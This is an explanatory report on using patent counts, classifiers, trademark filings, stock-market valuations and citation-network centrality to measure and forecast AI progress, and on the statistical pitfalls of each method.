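# Measuring AI progress from patents, trade secrets and open-weight releases

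## What is being measured, and why the choice of protection matters

Indicators of AI progress are public statistics that researchers, investors and governments use to estimate how fast artificial intelligence is advancing, in which directions, and which companies or countries are ahead. Most of them come from patent filings, the scores of AI models on standard tests, or models that developers publish for anyone to download. Where an advance shows up depends a good deal on how its owner chose to protect it. A company can patent a new technique, keep it secret, or publish the weights of a trained model, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A large developer may do all three with different parts of one system, so the same year's work can appear as rapid progress in one record and as very little in another.

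### Invention, capability and expected progress

"Progress" here covers three things, and one can easily change without the others. Invention is the creation of new techniques, such as a way of arranging a neural network, a training method or a cheaper way to run a model. Capability is what finished systems can do, such as writing working software or proving a theorem. Expected progress is a forecast of how fast capability will improve. Someone who argues that AI patents doubled last year, so AI systems must be improving twice as fast and will continue to do so, moves from invention to capability to expected progress and needs separate evidence for each step.

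Economists faced this problem long before AI. In the early 1950s, Jacob Schmookler compared patent counts with the efficiency of the US economy, hoping that patents would measure the output of invention and so explain economic growth. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1998), a survey first published in 1990, reports that he found little correlation. Schmookler kept using patents but came to treat them as an index of inventive activity, closer to a measure of effort than of results.

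Training compute is a further reason that invention and capability can diverge in AI. It is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the common kind of language model, a rule of thumb puts this at six operations per parameter (another word for a weight) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that runs a known recipe with ten times the compute will usually get a more capable model while inventing little or nothing, and the gain will not appear in patent records. Inventions can also be patented without making models more capable. The World Intellectual Property Organization, or WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, notes that some patents on generative AI describe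 a use of a model rather than the model underneath. A patent on sorting insurance claims with an existing model may be worth money, but it does not advance the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day.

Capability has to be measured separately, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that testers give to one model after another. A score of 60 percent means that a model got 60 percent of those tasks right under those conditions, not that it is 60 percent of the way to some larger goal. Once the best models score close to 100 percent, the benchmark can't register further improvement. Forecasting from past scores also requires an assumption about whether the things that drove the trend (bigger compute budgets, new techniques) will continue at the same rate.

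### What each form of protection requires and discloses

A patent gives its holder an exclusive right to a product or process. In exchange, the applicant must disclose technical information about the invention to the public, as WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. The invention must be new, useful, not obvious to a specialist, and of a kind that the law allows to be patented. US law excludes abstract ideas and laws of nature, which is a problem for AI because advances in the field are often mathematical. Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, reads US courts as having also grown stricter about AI. On this reading, applying machine learning to a familiar process is not enough, and the claim must show a concrete improvement in how the AI itself works. The application must also meet the enablement requirement, which means containing enough detail for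 a person of ordinary skill in the field to replicate the invention. In *What Proportion of Knowledge is Patented?*, de Rassenfosse (2025) gives this requirement as one reason why firms choose secrecy instead, especially for inventions that are hard to imitate from the outside.

In U.S. law, *Confidential status of applications; publication of patent applications* (2011) requires the patent office to publish an application promptly after 18 months, counted from the earliest filing date on which the applicant relies. WIPO treats 18 months as the typical lag in its worldwide counts. Applications published in October 2026 thus describe inventions filed with a patent office by about April 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and WIPO finds that the wave of research that followed appeared in the patent publications of 2024 and 2025.

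Some applications stay unpublished for longer. An applicant can ask the US patent office not to publish an application if it certifies at filing that it has not sought and will not seek protection in a country that publishes at 18 months. The application then becomes public only if the office grants the patent. *Requests for Nonpublication* (2022), a chapter of the office's manual, requires the applicant to intend not to file in such a country, so having no plans yet to do so isn't enough. The government can also impose secrecy orders on national-security grounds, and about 6,500 were in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the US National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026).

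Patent statistics also depend on whether they count applications or grants, which often come years later. By the end of 1984, Griliches reports, the US patent office had granted about 65,000 of the roughly 104,000 applications from 1980, and it was still expected to grant a few hundred more after 1988. Grant counts therefore reflect the office's behaviour as well as that of inventors. US grants fell through most of the 1970s, and Griliches attributes this to the office, which had lost resources and in 1979 had no budget to print patents it had already approved. Total applications had barely fallen, but the drop in grants fed a suspicion that technological opportunities were running out.

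Delay also distorts charts, because counts for the latest years look low until their patents become public. Every patent series in *The Geography of Private Sector Agricultural Innovation in the USA* (2026) dips at the end of its sample for this kind of reason, and a reader who didn't know this would mistake the dip for a slump in farm technology.

A patent family is the set of all filings, in any country, that cover one invention. If a company files in Japan in January 2025, it has twelve months to file the same invention elsewhere and keep the January date, under what the European Patent Office (EPO) calls the right of priority. If it files in the United States and at the EPO that December, it has three applications, which may produce anywhere from zero to three grants, but only one family. The US application becomes public from July 2026, because the 18 months before publication run from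 the Japanese filing. Counting families avoids counting the invention three times, but definitions of a family vary, and two careful counts of the same year's AI patents can differ for this reason alone. Members of the EPO's *DOCDB simple patent family* cover a single invention and share exactly the same priorities. The EPO's *INPADOC extended patent family* covers a technology and can include more documents, because each document needs only one priority in common with one other member.

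Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), nearly any kind of business or technical information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. This covers much that a patent would not, and Wright lists training data, tuning methods and the knowledge of which approaches failed. A trade secret involves no application, examiner or date, and its protection begins at once and lasts as long as the secrecy does. But the protection is narrower than a patent's. The law forbids theft, bribery and breach of confidence, but a rival who develops the same technique independently or reverse-engineers it may use it freely. Several companies can therefore hold the same secret, so an unpublished technique may give none of them an edge over the others.

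Trade secrets normally leave no public record, and outsiders cannot tell how many genuine ones exist. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the paradox that nobody can check whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without seeing the code, but showing the code may end the secrecy, so most companies simply assert that they have a secret.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights under a licence. Anyone with suitable hardware can test the model that day and test the same file again years later. The developer need not publish the training data, the code or the failed experiments, and outsiders can learn little from the weights alone about how the developer produced them. So an open release is good evidence of capability but much weaker evidence of invention, which is nearly the opposite of what a patent provides.

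Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, a study of corporate strategy from before the chatbot boom, count open-source licences as a form of protection alongside patents and trade secrets because the developer still sets the terms. Facebook, for instance, tried to add a clause to its React software under which users who sued it over patents would lose their licence, but dropped the idea after developers objected. Calvin and Leung found that large firms patented heavily while also sharing freely, since open work attracted researchers and brought customers to their cloud services. A firm that wants to do both may need to file for a patent before sharing an invention, because earlier disclosure can make it unpatentable unless the country allows a grace period, according to WIPO's *How to Protect Inventions through Patents*.

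### The count identity

The number of patents that an observer sees depends on how much people invent and on how often they choose to patent. The second quantity is the propensity to patent, the share of inventions that their owners patent:

observed patents = inventions × propensity to patent

For small changes, growth in the count is roughly growth in invention plus growth in the propensity. (With logarithms the sum is exact for changes of any size.)

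Suppose inventions in some field rise from 100 a year to 200, while the share that owners patent falls from 40 percent to 15 percent. The patent count falls by a quarter, from 40 to 30, even though invention has doubled. An analyst who assumed that the share was still 40 percent would divide 30 by 0.40 and report 75 inventions instead of 200. The count would rise in this example only if the share stayed above 20 percent.

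Griliches's model sets patents equal to a constant times the growth of economically valuable knowledge, plus random error. Using a constant assumes that the propensity to patent is fixed. He notes that a firm applies when the likely value of the patent exceeds the cost of applying and the harm from disclosure, so a rise in applications indicates more invention only if that balance stays the same. If a lead of a few months over rivals becomes more valuable, disclosure does more harm and the propensity falls. If competitors start building portfolios, the propensity rises. Calvin and Leung quote a Google patent lawyer who compared the need for a large defensive portfolio to "mutually assured destruction". WIPO counted 18,862 families of generative-AI patents published in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. These counts are equally consistent with a doubling of invention at a steady propensity and a flat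 rate of invention with a doubled propensity.

The same arithmetic applies to open releases. If ten models reach some level of capability in one year and developers open five of them, and the next year twenty models reach it and developers open three, the number of open releases falls even though more models have reached that level. Analysts more often track the best open model than the number of them, and that measure is even more fragile because one developer's decision to keep its next model closed can make progress appear to stall for a year.

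### Validity in level, in trend and in comparison

Whether an indicator is valid depends on how it is used. It is valid in level if its value is about right, so that 500 on the indicator means roughly 500 inventions. It is valid in trend if it rises and falls in proportion to what it is meant to measure. It is valid in comparison if it ranks firms or countries correctly and gets the gaps between them roughly right.

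An indicator can track trends accurately and still be wrong about levels or comparisons between countries. If owners always patent a tenth of their inventions, the patent count is far below the number of inventions but grows at the same rate. If one country patents 10 percent of its 1,000 inventions and another patents 50 percent of its 400, the first has 100 patents and the second has 200, even though the first has more inventions. Each country's count may track its own trend accurately for decades while the comparison between them remains wrong.

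In older industrial data, Griliches reports that differences in research spending explained about 90 percent of the variation in patent numbers between firms (the median R-squared), but only about 30 percent of the variation within the same firm over time. Research spending is only an input, but he argues that if it produces knowledge imperfectly, and the errors are independent, patents should follow knowledge at least as closely as they follow spending. This evidence suggests that patents were good for comparing firms but rather poor for tracking a firm's short-run changes.

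That ranking may not carry over to AI, where firms' habits differ so much. OpenAI held 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, by WIPO's count, against 1,083 patent families for Alphabet, Google's parent company. WIPO takes the small number as a sign that OpenAI relies on secrecy and speed. One firm's habits can also distort a country's total. Japan went from 398 generative-AI families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, overtaking South Korea. Nearly 3,000 of the new families came from SoftBank, which had filed virtually all of them in 2023. Without SoftBank, Japan's total would only have roughly doubled.

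### The views at issue

Griliches listed the faults of patents at length but still concluded that they are "a unique resource for the study of technical change". Patents carry dates, names, technical descriptions and citations, and they cover thousands of firms over many decades. The National Science Board publishes patent data because they record when inventors sought protection and in which technologies, but it does not regard the data as representative of all inventions or as a consistent measure of innovation. The case for using patents to measure AI progress depends on whether the propensity to patent is fairly stable or can be corrected for.

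Others answer that the work that matters most is secret. US companies rate trade secrets as more important than patents, and OpenAI's patents cover product features rather than the basic design of its models. They conclude that the only sound way to measure progress is to test capability directly, without tracking techniques. But outsiders can't test a closed model until its developer lets them, which may be some time after the model exists.

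A third camp considers open-weight models the best dated public record. Anyone can check a model's release date, and the model stays available, so testers can compare old and new models on the same benchmark, even one created after the older models were released. How much we can learn about the frontier from this record depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones and whether that gap stays constant.

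## Counting and valuing AI patents

One argument for using patents to measure AI progress is their broad coverage. For *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) searched about 7.7 million patents that the US patent office granted between 1976 and 2023. An examiner has checked each of these patents against the same legal tests, whereas nobody checks company press releases this way. Patents also list their owners, so analysts can match them to company accounts and compare companies in different industries, such as a chip maker and a bank. For publicly traded companies, economists can also estimate a patent's value from share prices.

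The alternatives to patents also have gaps. *Measuring AI Innovation with Trademark Data* (Castaldi, Castellacci and colleagues, 2026) compares patents with company surveys and text from company websites. Surveys are slow and hard to compare across years and countries. Websites cover more firms, but they take more resources to process and are also hard to compare over time. *Drivers of employment dynamics of AI innovators* uses a worldwide panel of firms with AI patents because patents let researchers identify AI innovators globally. It accepts that patents capture new products better than new processes. Training methods are processes, so this weakness affects much AI research.

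Neither the US nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, however, so every count depends on somebody's search method.

### How analysts identify an AI patent

The simplest way to count AI patents is to search their text for terms such as "neural network". Anyone can repeat the search, but it misses patents that describe the same thing in other words and picks up patents that mention the term in passing. Vocabulary also changes. WIPO counts few patents on "autoregressive" models, which generate text one piece at a time, and suspects that applicants now write "large language model" for much the same thing.

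Analysts can also search by the classification codes that patent offices assign to each document. Codes depend less on the applicant's wording, but they change slowly, and *Mapping technological innovation dynamics in artificial intelligence domains* points out that a search by code misses AI patents outside the chosen classes. Old searches also stop working when offices revise their codes. When the US patent office updated its AI data, it found that many of the codes in its earlier searches no longer existed. Many analysts therefore combine codes with keywords. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025), for example, uses codes together with a list of AI terms that users can easily update.

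A more ambitious approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort documents. The best-known dataset built this way is the US patent office's Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD), first released in 2021. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the office built it. The office divided AI into eight component technologies: machine learning, vision, speech, natural language processing, knowledge processing, planning and control, evolutionary computation, and AI hardware. For each component, it searched four classification systems and kept only the documents that all four searches returned. These documents, which almost certainly belonged to the component, formed the "seed" set. The office then drew a contrasting "anti-seed" set at random from documents that had no citation or family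 link to the seeds and generally belonged to different classes.

A neural network then learned to use the abstracts, claims and citations to tell the two sets apart. It gave every patent document a score between 0 and 1 for each component, and a document that scores at least 0.5 on any component counts as AI. This broad definition includes older and more general technologies as well as the deep learning behind current AI models.

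### Precision, recall and the AIPD's errors

Precision is the share of flagged patents that are AI patents. Recall is the share of all AI patents that the method flags.

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A search for the word "data" would have high recall and terrible precision, and a search for "convolutional neural network" would do the reverse.

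Fang and colleagues report that 40.5 percent of the patents the AIPD flagged as AI were correct (its precision) and that it found 37.5 percent of true AI patents (its recall). Their introduction at one point puts the correct share at close to 60 percent, but their results table confirms that this is the share of wrong flags. The dataset's accuracy, the share of all documents it labels correctly, was 87 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would also score above 80 percent because most patents have nothing to do with AI.

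These figures describe the original 2021 release and come from a test in which patent examiners who specialise in AI labelled 368 documents drawn at random from outside the training data. The examiners found the task hard too. Pairolero and colleagues report that the examiners achieved a precision of only 34.8 percent and a recall of 81.6 percent. Many applications describe software that receives a signal, processes it and acts on the result. Specialists disagree about when such software becomes AI, so the test compares the classifier with an uncertain standard.

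A method can also be wrong about most individual patents and still get the total roughly right. If N is the true number of AI patents and M is the number flagged, then N × recall and M × precision both equal the number of correct flags. It follows that

M = N × recall / precision

With the original release's figures, a set containing 1,000 true AI patents would receive about 926 flags, 375 correct and 551 wrong. The method would miss 625 AI patents, but the false flags would offset most of these, so the total would be only 7 percent too low. The count would also follow the trend in true AI patents if the ratio of recall to precision stayed constant.

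Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. Many of an industrial control company's patents could be wrongly labeled as AI, while many of a language-software company's AI patents are missed. Random misclassification also weakens any statistical link between a firm's AI patents and its later growth or productivity, so a study that finds no effect may have missed a real one because its list of patents was inaccurate.

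### What the later release changed

The newer release, AIPD 2023, covers 15.4 million patents and published applications. It uses a language model specialised in patent text and adds harder training examples, because seeds and anti-seeds are so easy to tell apart that a classifier trained only on them learns little about borderline cases. The team added 1,147 near-borderline documents labelled by graduate students, many of the examiners' labels from the original evaluation, and recent patents up to 2023.

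At the 0.5 cut-off, the new release flags about 50 percent more documents each year than the old one. Of the documents published from 1976 to 2020 that at least one release flagged as AI, 55 percent were flagged by only one. In machine learning, about 42 percent of the disagreements involved documents that one model scored close to 1 and the other close to 0.

To find out which release was right more often, reviewers labelled a sample of these disagreements from 2019. For AI as a whole, AIPD 2023 had a precision of 68 percent and a recall of 79 percent, against 50 and 21 percent for the original. This suggests a real improvement, but the percentages come from only 30 documents. Using 2019 also favoured the new model, because most of its borderline training examples came from 2018, and Pairolero and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound. The new release did worse than the original on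 AI hardware.

In a second check, three reviewers each read 100 documents that only the new release had flagged. They accepted 39 percent as AI overall, but one accepted 59 percent and another 20 percent. Since each reviewer had a random sample from the same pool, the gap probably reflects different ideas of what AI is. The office can't repeat its original test on the new release, because it has used the examiners' labels as training data. So there is no direct estimate of the current dataset's error rate across all US patents.

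The release includes the raw scores, so users can adjust the cut-off. Pairolero and colleagues estimate that a cut-off of about 0.86 gives a more realistic total for AIPD 2023, based on matching the old release at the cut-off where its precision and recall were equal.

### How the 2026 study tested its own classifier

Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80 percent of the patent office's labelled examples and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. They report a precision of 97.0 percent and a recall of 91.3 percent, compared with 40.5 and 37.5 percent for the AIPD. Their test was much easier than the AIPD's, because the examples were either clear AI patents (the seed set) or patents chosen for being far removed from AI (the anti-seed set), with few of the borderline cases that trouble human examiners.

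They also state that the newer AIPD paper gives no test results, but Pairolero and colleagues do report them, on documents held back from training. For machine learning, AIPD 2023 had an average precision of 83 percent and a recall of 94 percent on data that included some borderline cases. Fang and colleagues' classifier had 100 and 96 percent on its easier test set. Their classifier may well be better, but the gap is far smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

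Precision also depends on the share of positives in the test set, which was about a fifth for Fang and colleagues. If only 5 percent of patents belonged to some subfield and the classifier made errors at the same rates, its precision would drop from 97 to about 87 percent, because there would be more negatives to flag wrongly for each positive. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation* describes a more demanding check, in which six experts labelled a separate set of 6,000 entries.

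Fang and colleagues have better evidence from citations. They measured how often the patents that only one of the two classifiers had flagged cited, or were cited by, the patents that both had flagged, and divided this by the rate expected if citations were random. In every subfield, the patents that only their own classifier had flagged were more closely linked to the agreed AI patents than those that only the AIPD had flagged. This supports their claim to have improved on the AIPD, although it doesn't give an error rate.

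The method still defines AI very broadly. It labels 48,197 of the 227,499 US patents granted in 2023 as AI, or about a fifth, and most of those don't come from work on frontier models.

### Four definitions, two different trends

*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applied four definitions of AI to the same US patents from 1990 to 2019. A first version came out in 2022 as a preprint with a different title.

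| Definition | How it selects patents | Patents found | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Terms for neural networks, robotics and language processing | 54,000 | Accelerating |
| Scientific citations | Citations to AI research papers | 178,000 | Slowing |
| WIPO method | Classification codes combined with keywords | 159,000 | Accelerating |
| US patent office | Trained classifier | 595,000 | Slowing |

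Together the four lists contain 732,000 patents, but only 1.37 percent, or about 10,000, appear on all four. The overlap is low partly because the lists differ so much in size. Even if every patent on the keyword list had appeared on the other three, the overlap would have been only about 7 percent. Just under a fifth of the keyword patents appeared on all four. Depending on the definition, AI made up 3 to 17 percent of US patents in 2019.

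The disagreement about growth is more serious for anyone using patents to measure progress. At the end of the 2010s, an analyst could have used a respectable method to report either that AI invention was taking off or that it was levelling out. Over a longer period, the definitions agree. The 2022 version of *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues) found that all four showed a slowdown from 1990 to the early 2000s and an expansion from about 2010. Patent counts thus seem fairly dependable over a decade or more, but a change of pace over three or four years may be due to the definition.

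Hötte and colleagues suggest that the number of patents matched by the keyword list grew so fast partly because the list's terms relate to deep learning, where research had become concentrated. A narrow list like this may be closer to what people mean by AI today, but it could miss later kinds of AI. They name none of the four methods as best and recommend that analysts use several.

Worldwide totals vary just as much. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose data feed Stanford's AI Index, used codes and keywords to count just over 10,000 AI patents and about 65,000 applications published worldwide in 2020. Pairolero and colleagues compare this with nearly 150,000 AI documents from the US office alone, counted with the original AIPD at the cut-off that balances precision and recall.

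### WIPO's totals for generative AI

WIPO's count of generative AI patents is narrower, covering only models that produce text, images and other content. WIPO counted 37,808 generative AI patent families published in 2025, twice the 18,862 published in 2024. They made up 8.7 percent of the more than 435,000 AI families published in 2025, up from 4.2 percent in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The number of generative AI families grew by about 45 percent a year from 2017 to 2023.

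WIPO's 2024 report predicted that ChatGPT's release would lead to a delayed rise of this kind. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so the families published in 2025 mostly come from applications filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. The doubling therefore reflects a rush to file in the second year after ChatGPT's release and is not evidence about the pace of work in 2025 or 2026.

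The SoftBank filings that raised Japan's total also inflated the worldwide count, which would have grown by about 85 percent without them instead of 100 percent.

WIPO was able to predict the surge, which supports using patents as an indicator, since filings evidently respond to real events in a regular way. But the patents appeared after the capability, when hundreds of millions of people could already have tried ChatGPT. Grants arrive later still. Fang and colleagues find that US grants of AI patents declined after 2020, along with US grants in general, so their series was falling while language models were becoming famous.

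### From counting patents to valuing them

A simple count gives a patent on a chatbot's menu the same weight as one on a new network design. Analysts correct for this in three main ways.

The oldest way to value a patent is to count its forward citations, the citations it receives from later patents. This assumes that important inventions lead to more later work that builds on them. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so analysts usually compare a patent with others from the same year and field. They treat those near the top of each group as influential. A patent published in 2025 has had little time to collect citations from published applications, so the measure is weakest for the recent period that people most want to know about. Examiners also add citations, so a citation doesn't prove that one inventor learned from the other.

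Citations can also show how widely later inventors use a technology. Hötte and colleagues calculate an index of generality:

generality = 1 − Σ sⱼ²

Here sⱼ is the share of citations that come from technology class j, leaving out citations within the same class. If all the citations come from one class, the index is 0. If they come equally from four classes, each share is 0.25 and the index is 0.75. The keyword patents were the smallest of the four groups but had the highest generality, which suggests that many of the patents added by the broader definitions have narrower uses.

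International patent families offer a faster test, because analysts don't have to wait for other inventors. WIPO counts a family as international if offices in at least two jurisdictions have published it. Filing abroad costs money, so applicants who do it probably expect the invention to have commercial value. International families in generative AI rose 71 percent between 2023 and 2025, from 1,931 to 3,297, while the count of all families doubled in the second year alone. This suggests that much of the recent surge comes from inventions that their owners have not considered worth protecting abroad.

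But the gap has other causes. Only about 9 percent of the generative-AI families published in 2025 were international, partly because most generative-AI families come from China and Chinese applicants usually file at home. Many applicants also file first in their own country and add others later, so some of the newest families will become international. The measure reflects where a company sells its products as well as how good its inventions are.

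### What the stock market adds

In 2017, the economist Leonid Kogan and three co-authors published the standard method for valuing patents from share prices. They take a company's share return over the few days beginning with the grant and subtract the market's return. Most of what remains is noise, so they use a statistical model to estimate the part due to the patent. They multiply that part of the return by the company's market value to get a dollar amount, which they divide equally among all the patents the company received that day. They then scale the amount up, because investors had expected some of these grants and the share price had already risen.

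Suppose a company worth $100 billion receives ten patents in one day, and the model attributes a 0.1 percent rise in its market value to them. The rise is worth $100 million, or $10 million per patent. If investors had already put the chance of a grant at 56 percent, the figure Kogan and his co-authors use, the rise reflects only the remaining 44 percent of each patent's value, so the estimate becomes about $23 million per patent.

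Fang and colleagues used these published estimates for US patents and applied the same approach to listed Chinese companies. In both countries, AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in all seven subfields they studied. The premium was generally larger for software and data technologies than for hardware. Fang and colleagues cite this result as evidence against the suspicion that Chinese firms patent mainly to collect subsidies, since investors would have little reason to pay more for such patents.

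The premium may reflect which companies hold AI patents rather than how highly investors value AI inventions. The US office issues patents once a week, and a company such as IBM may receive dozens at a time. Because the method divides each day's gain equally, an AI patent and a non-AI patent that the same company receives on the same day get exactly the same value. Any premium must therefore come from differences between companies or between weeks. AI patents may belong more often to companies with very large market values, for which even a small percentage rise is worth a great deal. Fang and colleagues compare plain averages, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

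The method also measures private value, which is the worth of the exclusive right to its owner. Investors can usually read an application long before the office grants the patent, so much of the news on grant day is about the legal right, not the technology. A patent that blocks a rival could be very valuable without making any AI system more capable.

The estimates also exist only for companies with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in the years that Fang and colleagues cover, which end in 2023, so neither contributes to the premium. Universities and private start-ups are missing for the same reason. A later stock-market listing would not fill the gap, because there would still be no share price for the earlier dates. The premium is therefore evidence about large established companies, several of which build frontier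 models, and it leaves out some of the developers whose progress is of most interest.

### AI products that patents miss

Trademark records give some idea of how much AI activity takes place outside technical invention. A trademark protects a name or logo, and the application must describe the goods or services it will cover. Companies in every industry file for trademarks, usually when they bring a product to market.

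Castaldi and colleagues searched these descriptions in trademark filings at the European Union's intellectual property office. They updated a list of AI terms by adding newer words such as "driverless" and removing statistical terms such as "logistic regression" that no longer identify AI products reliably. They then matched the trademark filings, along with patent filings at the European Patent Office, to a database of more than 397,000 Italian companies for 2014 to 2023.

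They found 215 firms with AI trademarks and 35 with AI patents, and only four firms had both. A search of patents alone would have found about one in seven of these 246 firms. The number of firms filing AI trademarks rose substantially from 2018, to nearly 60 a year, while the number filing AI patents stayed about the same. Advanced manufacturers made up 31 percent of the patent filers but 18 percent of the trademark filers. Digital services firms made up 17 percent of the patent filers and 35 percent of the trademark filers. Electricity companies had the highest rate of AI trademarks of any industry but no AI patents.

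The word list seems accurate enough to support this comparison. It agreed with a language model's labels in 99 percent of cases, though high agreement is easy to reach when so few trademarks involve AI. In a harder test, the researchers read 200 trademarks that the word list and the model had labeled differently, and found that the word list was correct on 81 percent of them.

Italy may be an unusual case, as Castaldi and colleagues acknowledge, because it lacks the large AI companies that both invent technology and sell products based on it. Such companies might file both kinds of application, although this was also very rare in earlier evidence from other countries. A firm with only a trademark may have invented something and kept it secret, or it may have bought a model and put it into a billing service under a new name. Trademark examiners do not check for technical novelty, and companies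 have reasons to mention AI whether or not it does much in the product. A rise in AI trademarks is therefore reasonable evidence that more firms are bringing AI products to market, but it could happen even if the underlying models had stopped improving.

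## Forecasting improvement rates from patent citations

Patent counts and valuations describe past invention. To forecast how fast a technology will improve, researchers must also show that some feature of the patent record correlates with measured performance. The one established method, developed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, uses the position of a technology's patents in the citation network rather than their number. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) tested it on 30 technologies with long records of measured performance. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) then extended it to 1,757 technology domains, which contain about 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015.

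The method assumes that performance grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years:

q(t) = q(0) × e^(K × t)

Here q(t) is performance after t years and K is the improvement rate. Performance doubles every 0.69/K years. The measured K for processor chips is 0.363, so their performance doubles every 1.9 years.

The researchers usually report K as a percentage, so 0.363 becomes 36.3 percent a year. This percentage is close to ordinary annual growth for slow technologies but misleading for fast ones. The highest rate in the 2020 study, 228.8 percent, means K = 2.288, which would multiply performance by nearly 10 in a year. Ordinary growth of 228.8 percent would multiply it by about 3.3.

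### From citations to a rate

The first step is to define domains, which are sets of patents that achieve the same function using the same scientific principles. Each domain consists of the patents that belong to both a particular class in the old US classification and a particular class in the international one. For example, one domain contains the patents in both US class 715, which covers user interfaces and document presentation, and international class G06N, which covers computing based on particular models such as neural networks. The 1,757 domains built this way contain 97.2 percent of US patents.

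The researchers then compute each patent's citation centrality, which is the number of citation paths that run through it. A path is a chain in which each patent cites the one before. If two chains of earlier patents lead to a patent and three chains of later patents lead on from it, its centrality is 6. Unlike a simple citation count, which depends only on later patents, centrality is also higher for patents that bring together several earlier lines of work.

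There is independent evidence that the citation network contains information that simple citation counts miss. *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (Mariani, Medo and Lafond, 2017) compared how highly different measures ranked 112 patents that experts had judged historically significant. One measure was an age-adjusted version of PageRank, Google's method of scoring a page by the importance of the pages that link to it. For roughly the first ten years after a patent's issue, this score identified the significant patents better than citation counts did. But PageRank is a different kind of centrality, and Mariani and colleagues were looking for important patents, not measuring how fast technologies improve.

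Raw centrality depends on a patent's age and field, as citation counts do, and it also reflects the tendency of patents to cite others in their own field. To remove these effects, the researchers shuffle the citations at random 1,000 times, while keeping the number of citations between each combination of class and year the same. They then compare the patent's real centrality, c, with its average in the shuffled networks, μ, and divide by the standard deviation, s:

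z = (c − μ) / s

A positive z means that the patent is more central than expected from citation patterns in its field and year. Finally, they rank each patent's z among all patents from the same year, which gives a score between 0 and 1, with a typical patent at 0.5.

The average of these scores across a domain, measured three years after each patent's filing, is X. The formula for the improvement rate is

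K = exp(6.217X − 4.974) × exp(σ²/2)

The second factor, exp(σ²/2), converts the predicted median rate into the mean, where σ² is the variance of the prediction error on the log scale. This is needed because the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of K, and converting a prediction back from logarithms gives the median.

A domain of typical patents has X = 0.5. Before the correction, the exponent is 6.217 × 0.5 − 4.974 = −1.866, so K is about 0.155 and performance doubles every 4.5 years. For a domain with X = 0.9, the exponent is 0.621, K is about 1.86, and performance doubles every 4.5 months. The correction raises K by about a fifth in the first domain and about 30 percent in the second. Because the formula is exponential, each increase of 0.1 in centrality (X) nearly doubles K.

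### How well the formula fits measured technologies

Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the data behind the test in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. For each technology, they had a record of one performance measure, such as watts per kilogram for combustion engines or bushels per acre for hybrid corn. They plotted its logarithm against time and took the slope of the best-fitting straight line as the measured K. The rates ranged from 0.012 for hybrid corn to 0.651 for optical telecommunications. Some records have few data points, and those for fuel cells and industrial 3D printing have only five each.

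To test possible predictors, they repeatedly fitted the regression to a random half of the technologies and used it to predict the improvement rates of the other half, with patent data up to each successive year. The most reliable predictor was the average centrality of the patents that a domain's own patents cite. It accounts for 64 percent of the variance in improvement rates, a correlation of 0.8. The formula above instead uses the centrality of the domain's own patents, which predicts almost as well. An ordinary regression on the 30 published pairs of values reproduces the formula's two constants and gives a correlation of 0.78 between centrality and the log of the improvement rate.

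That is a strong result for so simple a predictor, but the errors for individual technologies are often large. These are some of the estimates based on cited patents, next to the measured rates:

| Technology | Measured K | Estimated K |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| Permanent magnets | 0.048 | 0.179 |
| Wind turbines | 0.092 | 0.066 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 |
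| Processor chips | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | 0.475 | 0.343 |
| Optical telecommunications | 0.651 | 0.375 |

The same regression gives a prediction interval, the range in which the true rate of a new domain should lie 95 percent of the time. At X = 0.5, where the central estimate is 0.155, the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.56, or from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 15 months. At X = 0.9 it runs from about 0.4 to more than 8, or from performance improving by half in a year to improving more than 4,000-fold. An interval this wide is consistent with almost any estimate of how fast AI is improving.

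One problem is that X = 0.9 lies outside the data. Electronic computation, the most central of the 30 technologies, has an X of only 0.763. The formula gives it a K of about 1 after the correction, so nobody has checked the formula against measured performance for estimates much above 100 percent a year. Electronic computation is also the closest of the 30 to software, and its estimated rate is three times its measured one. If the true relationship flattens at high centrality, all the fastest estimates are too high. One technology can't establish that, but this one strongly affects the fitted line. Without it, the estimate at X = 0.9 would rise from 1.86 to about 2.5.

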